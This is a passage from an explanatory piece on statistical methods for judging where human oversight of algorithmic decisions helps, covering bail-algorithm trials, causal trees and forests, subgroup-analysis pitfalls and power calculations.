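
### Correct decisions that prevent nothing

Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. The expected-loss formula, however, treats cash bail as correct for everyone who would reoffend after release, including people who would reoffend even with cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

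As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of people would reoffend after release, and bail would stop 5% of all people from doing so. Bail then prevents only one in five of those crimes. If cash bail is also equally burdensome for everyone who gets it, guilty or not, the threshold of 1.78 corresponds to a new crime being about eight times as bad as a cash bail requirement. The judge is the better choice for anyone who puts that figure lower. The 5% is uncertain, and the calculation assumes that the one-in-five figure also holds where the judge and the algorithm disagreed. Under these assumptions, the case for the judge is stronger than it appears from the published ratio.

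Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reached a similar conclusion from preliminary data in the same trial. They made stronger assumptions, which let them estimate how many people bail would deter. The judge's decisions were better than the algorithm's unless one counts a bad outcome as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

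In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) build the distinction into the weight they give each mistake. They divide people into those who would reoffend only if released, only if given cash bail, in both cases or in neither. A court can then count unnecessary bail, useless bail and bail that backfires as different mistakes. Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, so the researchers assume they have seen everything relevant that the judge saw.

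### Can the right weights justify any verdict?

Someone who wants to keep the pharmacist can say that a dangerous prescription is 30 times as bad as a delayed one, and someone who wants to save the salary can say it is 20 times as bad. No trial can show which is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about the risk score at which a court should act, which they call a normative choice, not an empirical one. If the evaluator chooses these weights after seeing the results, the verdict may be worth very little.

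The weights given to the two kinds of error can change which system is better only when one system makes more of one kind and fewer of the other. A system that makes fewer of both is better whatever the weights. The study of 62 bail judges avoided having to choose weights by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If two decision-makers release the same number of people, the one who releases an extra reoffender must also detain an extra person who would not have reoffended. Both kinds of error therefore rise together, so the weights don't affect which decision-maker is better.

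When there is a trade-off, researchers can publish the result for the whole range of cost ratios, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, so that readers can look up their own. Anyone who defends replacing the judge with the algorithm has to explain why the algorithm was not significantly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100 in the trial.

The same values can lead to different conclusions in different places. Imai and colleagues used data from 9,855 cases in a Utah trial of the same bail algorithm, where the judges were much harsher than the algorithm. Judges required cash bail against the algorithm's advice in 53% of all cases when they didn't see its recommendation, and in 46% when they did. Giving more weight to the harm of cash bail therefore made it more likely that judges did better with the recommendation than without it. In Dane County, giving more weight to the harm of unnecessary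 bail favoured the judge over the algorithm alone. Someone who thinks cash bail is very harmful therefore has reason to keep the algorithm from deciding in Dane County and to show its advice to judges in Utah.

A range from 0.01 to 100 includes ratios that hardly anyone would defend. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over a plausible range instead. Their example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors offer to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds some threshold. Recommended thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. A threshold of 2% implies that failing to treat one woman who will get cancer is as bad as treating 49 who won't. Of four prediction models, the one adjusted for a 2% threshold had the worst average loss over all possible thresholds but the best over the recommended ones. The choice of range can therefore also change which model scores best, which is a good reason to fix the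 range before anyone sees the results.

Researchers can also ask people how they would trade one error for another. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) put such choices to two samples of the British public. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* asked patients and medical staff how many false alarms they would accept from a more sensitive bowel scan. The median answer was 2,250 for each extra cancer found, but only 6 for each extra polyp. For cancer, patients would accept about 4,250 and professionals about 1,250.

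A hospital can't turn those answers into a single correct ratio, but it may not need one. If a more sensitive scan produced 500 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found, both groups would want it. At 2,000, the groups would disagree, and the hospital would have to decide whose values should count.

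## How do causal trees and related methods find the segments that matter?

Researchers came up with most of the segments described so far, such as complex child protection referrals or overrides with a poor profit forecast. People can easily overlook the feature that matters most, especially when a system records dozens. Causal trees and related methods search the data for segments where the effect of oversight differs.

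### Segments chosen in advance

*Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026) describes the traditional approach, in which researchers pick a feature based on a hypothesis, divide the cases by it, estimate the effect in each segment and compare the estimates. Many publish the plan before they see the data, so that readers know they did not choose the segments afterwards.

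An interaction test makes the comparison:

*z* = (effect in segment 1 − effect in segment 2) / √(*SE*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *SE*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here *SE* is the standard error of each effect. If the true effects are equal, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

People often skip this test and point out that the effect was significant in one segment but not the other. Suppose review adds 6 points of accuracy in one clinic and 3 in another, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first effect is significant (6 / 2.5 = 2.4) and the second isn't (1.2), but *z* for the difference is only 0.85, so there is no real evidence that the clinics differ.

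Zalando's second pricing experiment does pass the test. The effects of blocking the better-looking and the worse-looking overrides differed by 42.6 points. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 11 and 10 points. If the two estimates are independent, the difference has a *z* of −2.9 (*p* = 0.004).

Interaction tests need a lot of data. If a trial is just large enough to detect an average effect of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference in effect between two equal halves takes four times as many cases. A fixed list of segments also makes strong but unexpected differences hard to discover, which Wager and Athey (2017) give as a reason for their method in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*.

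### Why an ordinary decision tree looks in the wrong place

A decision tree divides cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is under 16. The final groups are called leaves. CART, the standard algorithm for growing such trees, picks the question that best separates cases with good outcomes from cases with bad ones. In records of oversight, that question will usually be about how difficult the case is.

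In this invented example, half the scans are easy, half come from an old scanner, and a lottery sends half of all the scans to a reviewer.

| Scans | AI alone | With review | Effect of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | +2 points |
| Hard | 61% | 63% | +2 points |
| Old scanner | 74% | 84% | +10 points |
| New scanner | 82% | 76% | −6 points |

An ordinary tree would split by difficulty, because easy scans are read correctly 34 percentage points more often than hard ones. Splitting by scanner would not improve its predictions, because 79% of scans from each scanner are read correctly when reviewed and unreviewed scans are pooled. But the effect of review varies greatly by scanner and not at all by difficulty.

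A partial fix is to give each leaf separate average outcomes for reviewed and unreviewed cases, and to choose the splits that best predict outcomes from those averages. Athey and Imbens (2015) point out in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* that this method does not favor splits that separate different effects over splits that only improve the prediction. In their simulations, such trees had 1.5 to 2.1 times the mean squared error of the causal tree, the method they proposed.

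A causal tree's predictions also can't be checked case by case, as an ordinary tree's can, because nobody can observe the effect of review in a single case. The causal tree therefore needs a score based only on group averages.

### Growing a causal tree

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into a training half and an estimation half.
2. In the training half, try every available split. On each side of a split, estimate the effect as the average outcome with review minus the average outcome without it.
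3. Keep the split with the best score, then repeat the search within each of the resulting groups.
4. Prune the tree by removing splits that do not hold up on other cases.
5. Sort the estimation half into the leaves of the finished tree and estimate the effect in each leaf from those cases alone.

The score in step 3 rewards differences in effect and penalises noise:

score = average squared effect − (2 / *N*) × sum over leaves of (*V*<sub>1</sub> / *p* + *V*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*))

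The average squared effect is the average of the leaves' squared estimated effects, weighted by each leaf's share of cases. *N* is the number of training cases, *p* is the share of cases reviewed, and *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>0</sub> are the variances of a leaf's outcomes with and without review.

The earlier example of cancellation shows how the reward works. Review lowered accuracy by 2 points on 80% of cases and raised it by 8 points on the other 20%. Without a split, the effect is 0, and so is its square. The right split gives

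0.8 × (−2)<sup>2</sup> + 0.2 × 8<sup>2</sup> = 3.2 + 12.8 = 16.

Splitting by something irrelevant, such as whether the case number is odd, leaves an effect of 0 on both sides, so the average squared effect is still 0. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. The overall average effect is the same however one divides the cases, so the split with the highest average square also spreads the effects furthest apart.

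These figures use the true effects. In real data, chance would make the estimated effects differ slightly even between odd and even case numbers, which is why the score includes a penalty. Suppose accuracy is around 90% throughout, half of the cases get reviewed, and each half of the data has 1,000 cases. The penalty is then 7.2 points per leaf. Half of that offsets the amount by which noise inflates the squared effects in the training half, and the rest allows for noise in the later estimates. On average, the right split raises the score by 12.4 and the irrelevant one lowers it by 3.6. With fewer than 225 cases in each half, even the right split would lower the score on average, because measuring two effects separately would add more error than it removed.

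The penalty also somewhat favors splits that predict outcomes, because a split that makes the outcomes within each leaf much more alike reduces *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>0</sub> and makes the effects easier to measure. A causal tree may therefore split by difficulty even when the effect is the same for easy and hard cases, though its splitting criterion favors such splits less than an ordinary tree's does.

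### Pruning and honest estimation

The score is much more lenient than an interaction test. If a split leaves the variances unchanged, the score rises whenever *z* is above 1.41 or below −1.41, which happens by chance for about 16% of irrelevant splits. With 20 irrelevant features that are unrelated to each other, at least one would almost certainly raise the score.

Pruning removes many of these splits. The algorithm repeatedly sets aside part of the training half, grows a tree on the rest, and scores smaller and larger versions of the tree on the part it set aside. It then keeps the size that scores best. Athey and Imbens divide the training half into five parts instead of the usual ten, because each part must contain enough treated and untreated cases to estimate an effect. For the same reason, they require at least 25 of each in every leaf.

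The estimated effects in the training half are still biased after pruning. The algorithm chose its splits partly because chance made the effects on either side look different, so the training cases will exaggerate the difference. Honest estimation avoids this bias by measuring the effects in the estimation half, which had no influence on the splits. The analyst can then treat the leaves as fixed in advance and use ordinary confidence intervals.

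In Athey and Imbens's simulations, when a causal tree used the same cases to find segments and to estimate the effects in them, its 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time. Honest estimation, which uses half of the cases for each task, raised this to 89% or 90%. However, using all 1,000 cases for both tasks gave a mean squared error 7% to 24% lower. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) argues that honest estimation helps in some settings and hurts in others. Honest estimation probably matters most to someone who will act on the size of the effect in a particular segment, and less to someone who only wants good predictions.

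Honest estimation doesn't improve the tree itself. If the training half produces a useless split, the estimation half will give unbiased estimates of two effects that hardly differ.

### Can an ordinary tree do the job after all?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects Without Causal Heuristics*, doubt that special scores are necessary. They grew ordinary CART trees that could split on whether a case was treated, then used honest estimation to measure the effect in each leaf. They assume that the population divides into parts, and that all cases in a part share one expected outcome if treated and one if untreated. Under that assumption, the segment with the largest effect must be one of those parts, so a tree that predicts outcomes well enough will find it. Such a tree could discover the scanner problem, because the scanner predicts accuracy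 once the tree has separated reviewed scans from unreviewed ones.

They also argue that scores based on effects are fragile. Each candidate split needs enough treated and untreated cases on both sides, and a shortage of either makes the estimated effect unstable.

They tested the idea on 77 datasets that combined real features with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The ordinary tree found the best segment of any method in 51.9% of the datasets, compared with 14.3% for the causal tree. The average true effect in the chosen segment was 10.5 for the ordinary tree and 7.8 for the causal tree.

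This is good evidence against dismissing ordinary trees, but the comparison tested only how well methods found the one segment with the largest benefit. An organisation with a single reviewer to place might want just that. An organisation that also wants to know where review does harm needs the rest of the tree to be accurate too.

### From one tree to a forest

A single tree can change a lot if a few cases change. It also treats cases on either side of a cut-off as different, however close together they are. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves that shallow honest trees can remain wrong for some kinds of case no matter how much data they get.

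Wager and Athey average many trees in what they call a causal forest. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the cases and divides it in two, using one part to choose the splits and the other to estimate the effects. This separation is called honesty. To predict the effect for a new case, the algorithm finds the case's leaf in every tree and averages the estimates. Each case helps choose the splits in some trees and estimate the effects in others, so all the data influences the splits even though each tree is honest.

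Averaging many trees into a forest makes the estimates less noisy and smooths out the sharp cut-offs. The forest compares each case with similar cases, using the trees to determine which features make cases similar. In simulations, forests did better than nearest-neighbour matching that treats all features equally, and their advantage grew with the number of features. Wager and Athey also prove that, in large samples, a forest gives valid confidence intervals for each kind of case. The proof assumes that outcomes change gradually as the features change, so it does not cover a reviewer whose usefulness drops abruptly at some threshold.

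The main drawback of a forest is that it is harder to read than a single tree. A hospital can print a tree with four leaves on a card, but nobody can read 2,000 trees. Athey and Imbens make a similar point about treatment guidelines, which doctors have to remember and apply. A forest suits software that decides, case by case, whether to call a reviewer, but a tree is better if people must understand the rule or argue about it.

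### Does the top group really gain more?

A forest predicts the benefit for every case, but those predictions may be worthless. Sorted-group effects are a simple way to check them. The analyst fits the model on one part of the data, uses it to rank the cases in another part by predicted benefit, and divides the ranking into, say, five equal groups. If the trial assigned treatment at random, treatment is also random within each group, so the analyst can measure the real effect in each one. The check works for any prediction method because it uses the predictions only to sort the cases.

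Imai applies it to a job-training trial with 722 participants. The next table shows the measured effects of training on annual earnings after a causal forest ranked the participants. The middle column uses a single split of the data, with two thirds for fitting and one third for checking. The right-hand column uses cross-fitting, in which each third is used once for checking.

| Predicted benefit | Single division | Cross-fitting |
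|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +$3,400 | −$3,720 |
| Second fifth | +$130 | +$1,050 |
| Third fifth | −$850 | +$5,320 |
| Fourth fifth | −$1,910 | −$2,640 |
| Highest fifth | +$7,210 | +$4,550 |

The top group gained in both columns, and neither of its 95% intervals included zero. Results for the other groups were inconsistent. The lowest fifth gained in one column and lost in the other, and with cross-fitting the third fifth did much better than the fourth.

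Imai also describes two formal tests. The first, an interaction test for more than two segments, checks whether the effect is the same in every group. With cross-fitting, it rejected equal effects for the causal forest (*p* below 0.001), but not for two other prediction methods, BART (*p* = 0.80) and the lasso (*p* = 0.056). The second checks whether the effects rise in the predicted order, and it did not reject that order for the forest (*p* = 0.69). This is hard to reconcile with the right-hand column, where the intervals for the third and fourth fifths don't overlap. The forest may have found some people who gained a lot, but its ranking of everyone else seems unreliable.

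The earlier model for predicting which radiologists would gain more from AI failed a check of this kind. A model can fail even when people do differ in how much they gain, because the recorded features may have little to do with those differences.

Five equal groups may also be the wrong size. Imai describes a method that uses the data to choose the size of the top group and sets a lower limit on that group's benefit, adjusted for the choice of size. In his simulations, this limit held about 95% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for an ordinary limit that ignored the choice.

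He used it on a trial of oestrogen in 252 patients with late-stage prostate cancer, where the average effect was a loss of 0.3 months of life. A causal forest selected 18.8% of patients, who gained an estimated 27.2 months, though the size of the gain is very uncertain, with a lower limit of 4.5 months at 90% confidence. If those estimates are right, the other patients lost nearly 7 months on average, which almost cancelled the gain in the overall average. The lasso selected 91.2% of patients, with no clear benefit.

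### Trees and searches for Simpson reversals

Causal trees work best with randomised data. Ordinary records can have the escalation problem described earlier. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) deals with this by dividing the cases in two stages.

The first stage ignores outcomes. It looks for splits that make the treated and untreated cases in each group as similar as possible, which it measures as

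distance = average similarity among treated cases + average similarity among untreated cases − 2 × average similarity between treated and untreated cases.

If both sets of cases have the same mix of features, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. In the escalation example, this stage would split the cases by difficulty, because reviewed cases differ so much in difficulty from unreviewed ones.

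The second stage searches each balanced group for smaller groups whose opposite effects cancel out in the average. It splits a group only if treating one side and not the other would give better results than treating everyone or no one. Balancing comes first because a difference in the mix of cases could otherwise look like a difference in effect. Teng and Lin call both problems, uneven mix and cancellation, Simpson's paradox.

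They tested the method in four ways:

- In simulations with 2,000 cases each, it produced smaller trees with better-balanced groups than other tree methods. A competitor called LinearDML estimated the effects more accurately but left the groups less balanced.
- In data on Michigan voters, the researchers planted an imbalance and a set of opposite effects. The method found all four of the features they had used, while a combination of two existing methods missed some.
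- In records comparing 185 job trainees with 429 people from a national survey, the estimated effect on earnings was slightly negative overall but positive in all three groups the tree found.
- Among 482 students of the programming language Python, optional code examples had almost no effect on average (0.008), but an effect of 0.23 on slow, steady learners with low entry scores.

The job-training result is weaker than it sounds because the overall interval and all three group intervals include zero. The interval for the slow learners excludes zero (0.07 to 0.40), but the method appears to have used the same students to find that group and to estimate its effect, which honest estimation was meant to prevent. The students also chose whether to use the examples, so an unrecorded trait such as motivation could explain some of the difference.

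The user must also decide which features are safe to split by. Teng and Lin warn against colliders, which are features that both the treatment and the outcome influence. An example in oversight records might be whether someone later complained about the decision.

A more mechanical approach is to search a table for every reversal. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) wrote software that compares two groups, splits both by another feature, and records whether the comparison changes direction. It repeats this for every combination of features, including within smaller parts of the table. They tested it on four public datasets.

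| Dataset | Records | Features | Reversals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 48,842 | 8 | 3,880 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 22 | 6,878 |
| Loan applications | about 3 million | 12 | 18,330 |
| Diabetes | 253,681 | 35 | 1,464,250 |

Between 20% and 48% of these reversals duplicated others, because different features picked out exactly the same records. Even without the duplicates, there were more than a million in the diabetes data. This is consistent with the low rate in the simulations cited earlier, since a search through enough combinations will find many rare events. The definition of a reversal is also broad enough to include cases in which the two groups differ overall but are equal after the split.

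The researchers checked how fragile the reversals were by changing the outcomes of 5% of the relevant records at random, 10,000 times for each reversal. Reversals based on larger groups persisted more often. An organisation could use the software to find comparisons to examine more closely, but would still need Pearl's criterion to decide which figures to believe.

### What an oversight study has to record

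To find where human review helps using any of these methods, a study needs to record what was known about each case before the review, including the AI's recommendation, its confidence, and the type of case. To learn whether some reviewers do better than others, it should also record who would review each case, even if the lottery then leaves the case to the AI.

Cases should be assigned to review at random. If they aren't, the records must include everything that influenced both which cases were reviewed and how they turned out. Either way, every kind of case needs some chance of being reviewed and some chance of not being reviewed. For non-random records, Wager and Athey describe a variant of the causal tree that chooses splits based on which cases received the treatment (here, review) and uses outcomes only to estimate effects.

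The methods also assume that treating one case doesn't affect another. This could easily fail in oversight, because a reviewer who has just spent an hour on hard cases may be careless with the next one. Recording the order of the cases would at least let researchers check for this.

The study also needs outcomes measured the same way for cases with and without review. Selective labels make this difficult in courts, but the Dane County bail trial suggests a way around the problem. Imai scores each case 1 if the judge released someone who reoffended, −*r* if the judge released someone who did not, and 0 if the judge required cash bail, where *r* is the cost ratio. The difference in average score between cases with and without the algorithm's advice equals the difference in expected loss, both overall and within any segment defined before the hearing. A causal tree could therefore use this score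 as its outcome.

Imai does not report a causal tree or forest for that trial. A tree would show where the algorithm's advice helps the judge, but not where the judge improves on the algorithm, because the algorithm never decided a case alone.

The trial was also small for this purpose. Honest estimation would leave about 945 of the 1,891 cases in the interim data for measuring effects. A segment containing a fifth of those would have about 95 cases with the advice and 95 without. For an outcome that occurs in a quarter of cases, the standard error of the effect would be about 6 percentage points, so the study would probably detect only effects of around 18 points or more.

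## How can one tell a real segment from a chance pattern?

Anyone who searches enough segments will find one where the effect looks different, even if it is the same in all of them. The best-known demonstration is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial in which about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks took aspirin or a placebo for a month. Aspirin cut deaths by 23%, far more than chance could plausibly explain. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of the *Lancet* wanted a table of results for different types of patient. The researchers agreed on condition that the table's first line compared patients by star sign.

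Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the numbers of deaths.

| Star sign | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis but seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns. The researchers got the Libra and Gemini result by looking at all 12 signs and combining the two least promising.

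An interaction test would not have shown that the star-sign result was a chance pattern. If equal numbers of Libras and Geminis took aspirin and placebo, the difference between the top two rows has a *z* of about 2.4 (*p* = 0.02), which normally counts as fairly good evidence. But that *p*-value is valid only if someone had chosen Libra and Gemini in advance. There are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12. Even if aspirin works equally well for everyone, comparing the worst two signs with the other ten gives a *z* of about 2.1 on average, so 2.4 is not unusual.

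### Twenty tests and one real segment

Suppose review has no effect in any of 20 segments, and an analyst tests each one at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%.

Now suppose review does have an effect in one of the 20 segments, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. On average, the analyst will find 0.8 real effects and 0.95 false ones (5% of 19). A significant result is then slightly more likely to be false than real.

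The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts only if its *p*-value is below 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, but the study then needs more data to detect the real effect.

### How many cases does a segment need?

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, notes that 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors away from zero. With *n* cases in each arm (here, *n* with review and *n* without), the standard error of the difference is √(2 × variance / *n*). Setting the effect equal to 2.8 of these and solving for *n* gives

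*n* = 2 × 2.8<sup>2</sup> × variance / effect<sup>2</sup> ≈ 16 × variance / effect<sup>2</sup>.

For a yes-or-no outcome with an average rate of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose review raises accuracy from 60% to 80% in a segment that makes up 2% of cases, and does nothing elsewhere. It then raises overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. If overall accuracy is about 90%, detecting that takes

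16 × 0.09 / 0.004<sup>2</sup> = 90,000 cases per arm.

Within the segment, accuracy averages 70% and the effect is 20 points, so the same formula gives

16 × 0.21 / 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 84 cases per arm.

About 4,200 randomly chosen cases would include 84 from the segment. An analyst who knows where to look needs far less data, as in the earlier example of a rare segment. The next table shows how much of that advantage remains if the analyst must test many such segments and applies the Bonferroni correction.

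| Segments tried | Required *p*-value | Cases from the segment, per arm | All cases, per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 84 | 4,200 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | about 157 | about 7,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | about 252 | about 12,600 |

The advantage falls from 21-fold to about 11-fold with 20 segments, and to about 7-fold with 1,000. An advantage remains because the effect is so large and concentrated. The calculation also assumes that one of the segments tried has exactly the right boundaries. If the closest one includes many unaffected cases, the effect within it will be smaller and harder to detect.

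Splitting the data is a bad idea if the effect is the same everywhere. Detecting a uniform gain of 2 points takes about 3,600 cases per arm. Dividing those cases into 50 equal segments would leave only 72 per arm in each, and nearly all the segments would show no significant effect even though review helped in every one. Peto warns that such false negatives can lead doctors to withhold a useful treatment.

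### Why differences are harder to find than effects

Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of the cases takes four times as much data as detecting an average effect of the same size. Gelman points out that the difference is also often smaller than the average effect. If a treatment adds 25 points in one half and 15 in the other, the average effect is 20 and the difference is 10. Halving the size quadruples the required number of cases again, so the study needs 16 times as many cases to detect the difference as to detect the average effect.

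A study with 80% power to detect the average effect would have only 10% power to detect such a difference. If it did find a significant difference, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true difference, because only an exaggerated estimate could reach significance.

The factor of 16 applies only when the difference is half the average effect. With effects of 30 and 10 points, the factor is 4, and with effects of 40 and 0, it is 1. In the invented example of the two scanners, review raised accuracy by 10 points on the old scanner and lowered it by 6 on the new one. The average effect was 2 points and the difference was 16, so detecting the difference would take only a sixteenth as many cases as detecting the average. Gelman's rule is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that review helps somewhat more in one place than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can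 help in one place and harm in another.

### Where causal trees and forests go wrong

Causal trees search for segments automatically, which saves work but raises the risk of finding chance patterns. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, prove that a tree can be accurate on average and still badly wrong for some kinds of case. This holds even in what should be the easiest situation, a randomised trial in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

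If the effect is the same for every case, the tree has only noise to split on. Averages based on a handful of cases vary the most, so the split that seems to separate the effects best often cuts off a small group at the edge of a feature's range, such as the few oldest patients. The estimate for that group is very imprecise. More data helps little, because a tree can cut a tiny group off a large dataset too. Honest estimation doesn't solve this either, because the half of the data reserved for estimation will also contain few such cases.

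The proof allows leaves of almost any size, whereas Athey and Imbens require at least 25 treated and 25 untreated cases in each leaf. That minimum helps, but if accuracy is about 90%, an effect estimated from 25 reviewed and 25 unreviewed cases has a margin of error of about 17 points. A much higher minimum would reduce the noise but could prevent the tree from isolating a small segment that really is different. Cattaneo and colleagues add that existing guarantees for causal forests assume that every split leaves a fixed share of the cases on each side, which often isn't true in practice.

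Honest estimation can also make predictions less accurate. In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without it on about 7,000 datasets with simulated outcomes. Where effects differed strongly, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to predict them equally well. Where the differences were hardest to detect, honest forests needed about 7% less. Forests without honest estimation predicted better in three quarters of the datasets, but their worst failures were worse. The paper still recommends honest estimation for confidence intervals and tests, which one needs to decide whether a segment is real.

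Averaging a forest's predictions by group causes a different problem. A hospital might average the predicted benefit of review over all scans from one clinic and report the result as the effect in that clinic. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give the wrong answer even with data from a randomised trial. A model that fits the whole dataset well tends to pull its predictions towards the overall average, and its errors may cancel out across all cases but not within a small group.

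They checked this at Booking.com, which had offered a free benefit in 18.5 million randomly chosen browsing sessions and withheld it in another 18.5 million. For each country, they compared the average effect a model predicted with the one the experiment measured. In the five largest countries, which supplied more than three quarters of the sessions, the gap was at most one standard deviation of the measured country effects. In the smallest countries, it ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations. Some of that gap must be noise in the measured effects, which are least precise in small countries. But correcting the predictions shrank the largest gap to just over 1 standard deviation on data held back for checking, so at least part of the bias was real.

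The correction should usually be partial, because the estimated bias is itself noisy. The share of it to remove is

bias<sup>2</sup> / (bias<sup>2</sup> + standard error<sup>2</sup>).

Suppose a forest predicts that review adds 2 points in a clinic, but the trial shows a gain of 8. The estimated bias is then 6 points. If its standard error is 3, the correction removes 6² / (6² + 3²), or 80%, of that bias, and the corrected effect is 6.8 points. When Persson and colleagues removed all of the estimated bias in every country, the largest error in the other direction got worse.

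Many users of these methods skip the checks. *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024) reviewed 133 published papers, many with small samples. Of these, 33 included a histogram of the predicted effects, which can't distinguish real differences between people from noise. Another common output, found in 35 papers, was a list of the features that the forest had split on most. Such lists usually have no confidence intervals, and a researcher who uses a list to choose which segments to test may be testing a chance pattern. Only nine papers included a formal measure of how well the forest ranked people by benefit.

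Rehill recommends first testing whether the effect varies at all, for example on data the forest hasn't used. Hou and Fernández-Loría ran such a test on 200 datasets in which the effect was the same for everyone, and it wrongly found variation in only 1.5% of them.

### What each safeguard prevents

Naming a segment before seeing the results prevents an analyst from choosing it because it looks striking. Peto would take one such segment fairly seriously if researchers also predicted the direction of the difference. For example, researchers expected clot-dissolving drugs to work better the sooner patients got them, and some trials planned to test this. A plan that names a dozen segments gives much less protection, because it still allows a dozen chances for a false finding.

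Interaction tests keep people from mistaking a difference in significance for a difference in effect, which was the error in the earlier example of two clinics. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests this mistake is one of the main reasons so many small studies report interactions.

Testing a segment on held-out data, as honest estimation does, prevents the search from exaggerating the effect it finds. But the held-out data comes from the same study as the rest, with the same reviewers and the same version of the AI. A segment might depend on one of those, and only a new study can show whether it persists when they change.

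Chance patterns tend to disappear even under small changes to the analysis. CTSU, a clinical trials unit in Oxford, gives an example from ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol. Leo was the only star sign with a significant benefit when the researchers counted deaths over the first day or so, but Scorpio was the only one when they counted deaths over the first week. By contrast, Zalando's forecasts picked out the worse overrides in both of its experiments.

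Shrinkage keeps people from taking extreme results at face value, both for segments and for judges. If aspirin's effect varies between star signs no more than chance would produce, the estimated true variance is zero, and the estimate for every sign is the overall reduction of 23%.

### How medicine grades such claims

Medical researchers have turned several of these safeguards into a checklist called ICEMAN, the Instrument to Assess Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. For a randomised trial, it asks:

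- Did the researchers predict the direction of the difference?
- Did earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did they test only a few features?
- If the feature is a continuous one, such as age, did they avoid using the results to choose the cut-off?

The answers lead to a rating from very low to high, and no single question decides it. The split between Zalando's better-looking and worse-looking overrides would rate well because the company's own forecasts sorted them before anyone saw the results, there were only two groups, and the interaction test gave *p* = 0.004. The aspirin result for Libra and Gemini passes the interaction test but fails nearly every other question.

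The PATH statement, published by an expert panel in 2020, advises on models that combine many features. It distinguishes risk models, which group patients by how likely they are to have a bad outcome, from effect models, such as causal forests, which predict each patient's benefit directly. The panel recommends a risk model whenever a trial shows an overall effect, and prefers effect models where researchers already have good reason to expect particular differences in benefit.

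*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that cited the statement. Using criteria adapted from ICEMAN, the reviewers judged 87% of the differences claimed from risk models credible, but only 32% of those from effect models. Effect models typically considered 17 features, and researchers had tested only 10 of the 41 effect models on a separate group of patients.

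The criteria partly explain the contrast between 87% and 32%, because they favour a single score with a well-understood link to benefit. More than half of the claims from risk models also followed almost directly from arithmetic, because the same percentage reduction prevents more deaths among people at high risk, as with the blood pressure drugs described earlier.

The panel urges particular caution when a trial finds no overall effect. Selby and colleagues found 12 effect-model analyses of such trials. Researchers claimed to have found differences in 11 of them, but only three of those claims were credible. An average near zero is no reason to stop looking, because benefits and harms can cancel out. But researchers with a disappointing average have the strongest motive to find a segment where the treatment worked, so anything they find needs confirmation in new data.

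### When is the average the best guess?

Peto argues that the overall result of a trial is often a better guide to a segment than the segment's own result. He would apply the overall percentage reduction to each patient's risk. Doctors could still treat high-risk and low-risk patients differently without claiming that the drug works differently in the two groups.

If the average effect is well measured, it is a better guess for a segment than the segment's own result when true effects vary across segments by less than that result's standard error. Guesses based on the average are typically wrong by the standard deviation of the true segment effects, while guesses based on a segment's own result are typically wrong by its standard error.

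For example, suppose the true effect of review varies between segments with a standard deviation of 3 points, and accuracy is around 80%. The table below shows the typical error of each guess.

| Cases per segment | Overall average | Segment's own result | Shrunken result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reviewed, 100 not | 3.0 points | 5.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 reviewed, 1,000 not | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

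The average is a better estimate than the segment's own result in the small segment, but a worse one in the large segment. It becomes worse at about 360 cases per arm. Shrinkage is better than both in either segment, though in the small one it barely improves on the average.

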